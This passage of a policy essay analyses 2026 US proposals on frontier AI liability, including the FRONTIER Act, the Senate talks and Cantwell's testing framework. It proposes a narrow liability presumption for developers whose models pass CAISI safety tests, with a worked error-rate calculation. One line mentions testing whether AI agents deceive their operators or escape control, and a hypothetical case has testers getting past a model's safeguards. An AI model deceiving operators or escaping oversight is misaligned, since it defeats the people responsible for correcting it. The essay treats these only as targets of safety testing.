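Most claims against developers would probably survive as well. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Unlike the June draft, it would not limit this ban to three years. It would preserve generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. If the families argued that Selwood should have warned the public about its test results, Selwood might reply that this would be a new disclosure duty, but the exception for general laws should defeat that argument.

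The bill is weaker on coverage. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, so the law could apply to a developer without covering some of its most capable models.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July and shows no vote.

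Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a duty of care and a power to block releases, but their talks produced no text. According to Stan, their ideas would let a developer challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer would have an official judgement about its care to show a jury only if the secretary requested, examined and formally accepted that proof.

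A main dispute was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of "independent judges". By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote on a bill would have to wait until after the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own six-point framework on 7 October. Under the framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide suggested that government experts might test for help with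 biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The framework has no legislative text and leaves penalties undecided.

Cantwell's framework would work well alongside Trahan's CLAIM Act, because the framework would produce better evidence about models and the act would help injured people use that evidence in court.

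Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Cantwell may well chair the committee from January. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes.

### A narrow presumption

Suppose Congress did create binding standards and wanted to give developers some credit for meeting them. The most defensible reward would be a presumption that a developer took reasonable care over one tested danger. It might work like this:

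- CAISI adopts a standard for a single danger, such as help with cyber-attacks, after public comment. The standard specifies which attacks a model's safeguards must withstand and how much time and computing the testers must spend.
- A developer that meets the standard gets a presumption, in lawsuits over that danger only, that its safeguards were reasonable and its design was not defective.
- An injured person can rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable developer would have done more.
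- The presumption covers the version that CAISI tested, with the safeguards it had at the time, and expires after six months unless the developer passes again.
- The developer loses it by hiding relevant information from CAISI, by making a material change without a new test, or by failing to act promptly on a credible warning.

The presumption is much weaker than the protection some business-friendly groups favour. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, also limits protection to the part of a product that met the government's rules. But one option in its *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act* removes liability for that part altogether, except in cases such as manufacturing faults. Under the presumption, the families could still win by proving that Selwood should have done more.

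In the original hospital case, Selwood would not qualify at first, because CAISI found a way past its safeguards. It would have to repair them and pass a new test that included variations on the prompt. If it passed and the criminal then found a method nobody had thought of, the presumption would apply and the families would probably lose. If Selwood had already received the researcher's email, it would have lost the presumption, and the case would go ahead under ordinary negligence law. The presumption would not affect a parent suing over a suicide.

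The law would have to define a material change. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is a reasonable start. It covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as letting users retrain it, publishing its weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Selwood should also lose the presumption if it weakened the safeguards CAISI had tested.

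Judges should decide for themselves whether a developer hid something, without waiting for CAISI to accuse it. Congress would need to say so expressly, because courts have struggled with similar exceptions for drug makers since *Buckman*. The families would also need to see Selwood's internal documents before the judge applied the presumption, because they could seldom prove concealment without them.

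The main benefit is that developers would have a reason to do things they can now refuse. Selwood would want CAISI to retest its repair. It would also have more reason to share its own bad results, because it could lose the presumption by hiding them. CAISI could also ask for deeper access, such as permission to retrain a model. Careful developers would get some protection from juries judging them with hindsight, and every developer would know in advance what the standard required.

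The weakness is that the presumption would also protect some careless developers. Whether it did more good than harm would depend on how well the test separated them from careful ones. Suppose that, under ordinary law, courts wrongly hold 10% of careful defendants liable and wrongly clear 20% of careless ones. Suppose the presumption halves the number of careful developers who lose, to 5%, but doubles the number of careless developers who win, to 40%. If c is the share of careful developers among those that use the presumption, it reduces the total number of mistakes only if

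(10% − 5%) × c > (40% − 20%) × (1 − c),

which works out at c > 80%. For 100 lawsuits, the totals would be:

| Careful developers among the 100 | Mistakes under ordinary law | Mistakes with the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 13 | 15.5 |
| 80 | 12 | 12 |
| 90 | 11 | 8.5 |

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that wrongly blaming a developer is as bad as leaving a victim without compensation. Many people would think denying compensation to the family of someone who died was worse, and they should demand a share well above 80%.

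Passing a test might not raise the share that high. The test measures the model and its safeguards, but negligence also depends on what the developer did after launch. Because lawsuits follow harm, developers that passed and were later sued would probably include a higher proportion of careless ones than all developers that passed. Without published detection rates for CAISI's tests, Congress could not yet estimate the share even roughly.
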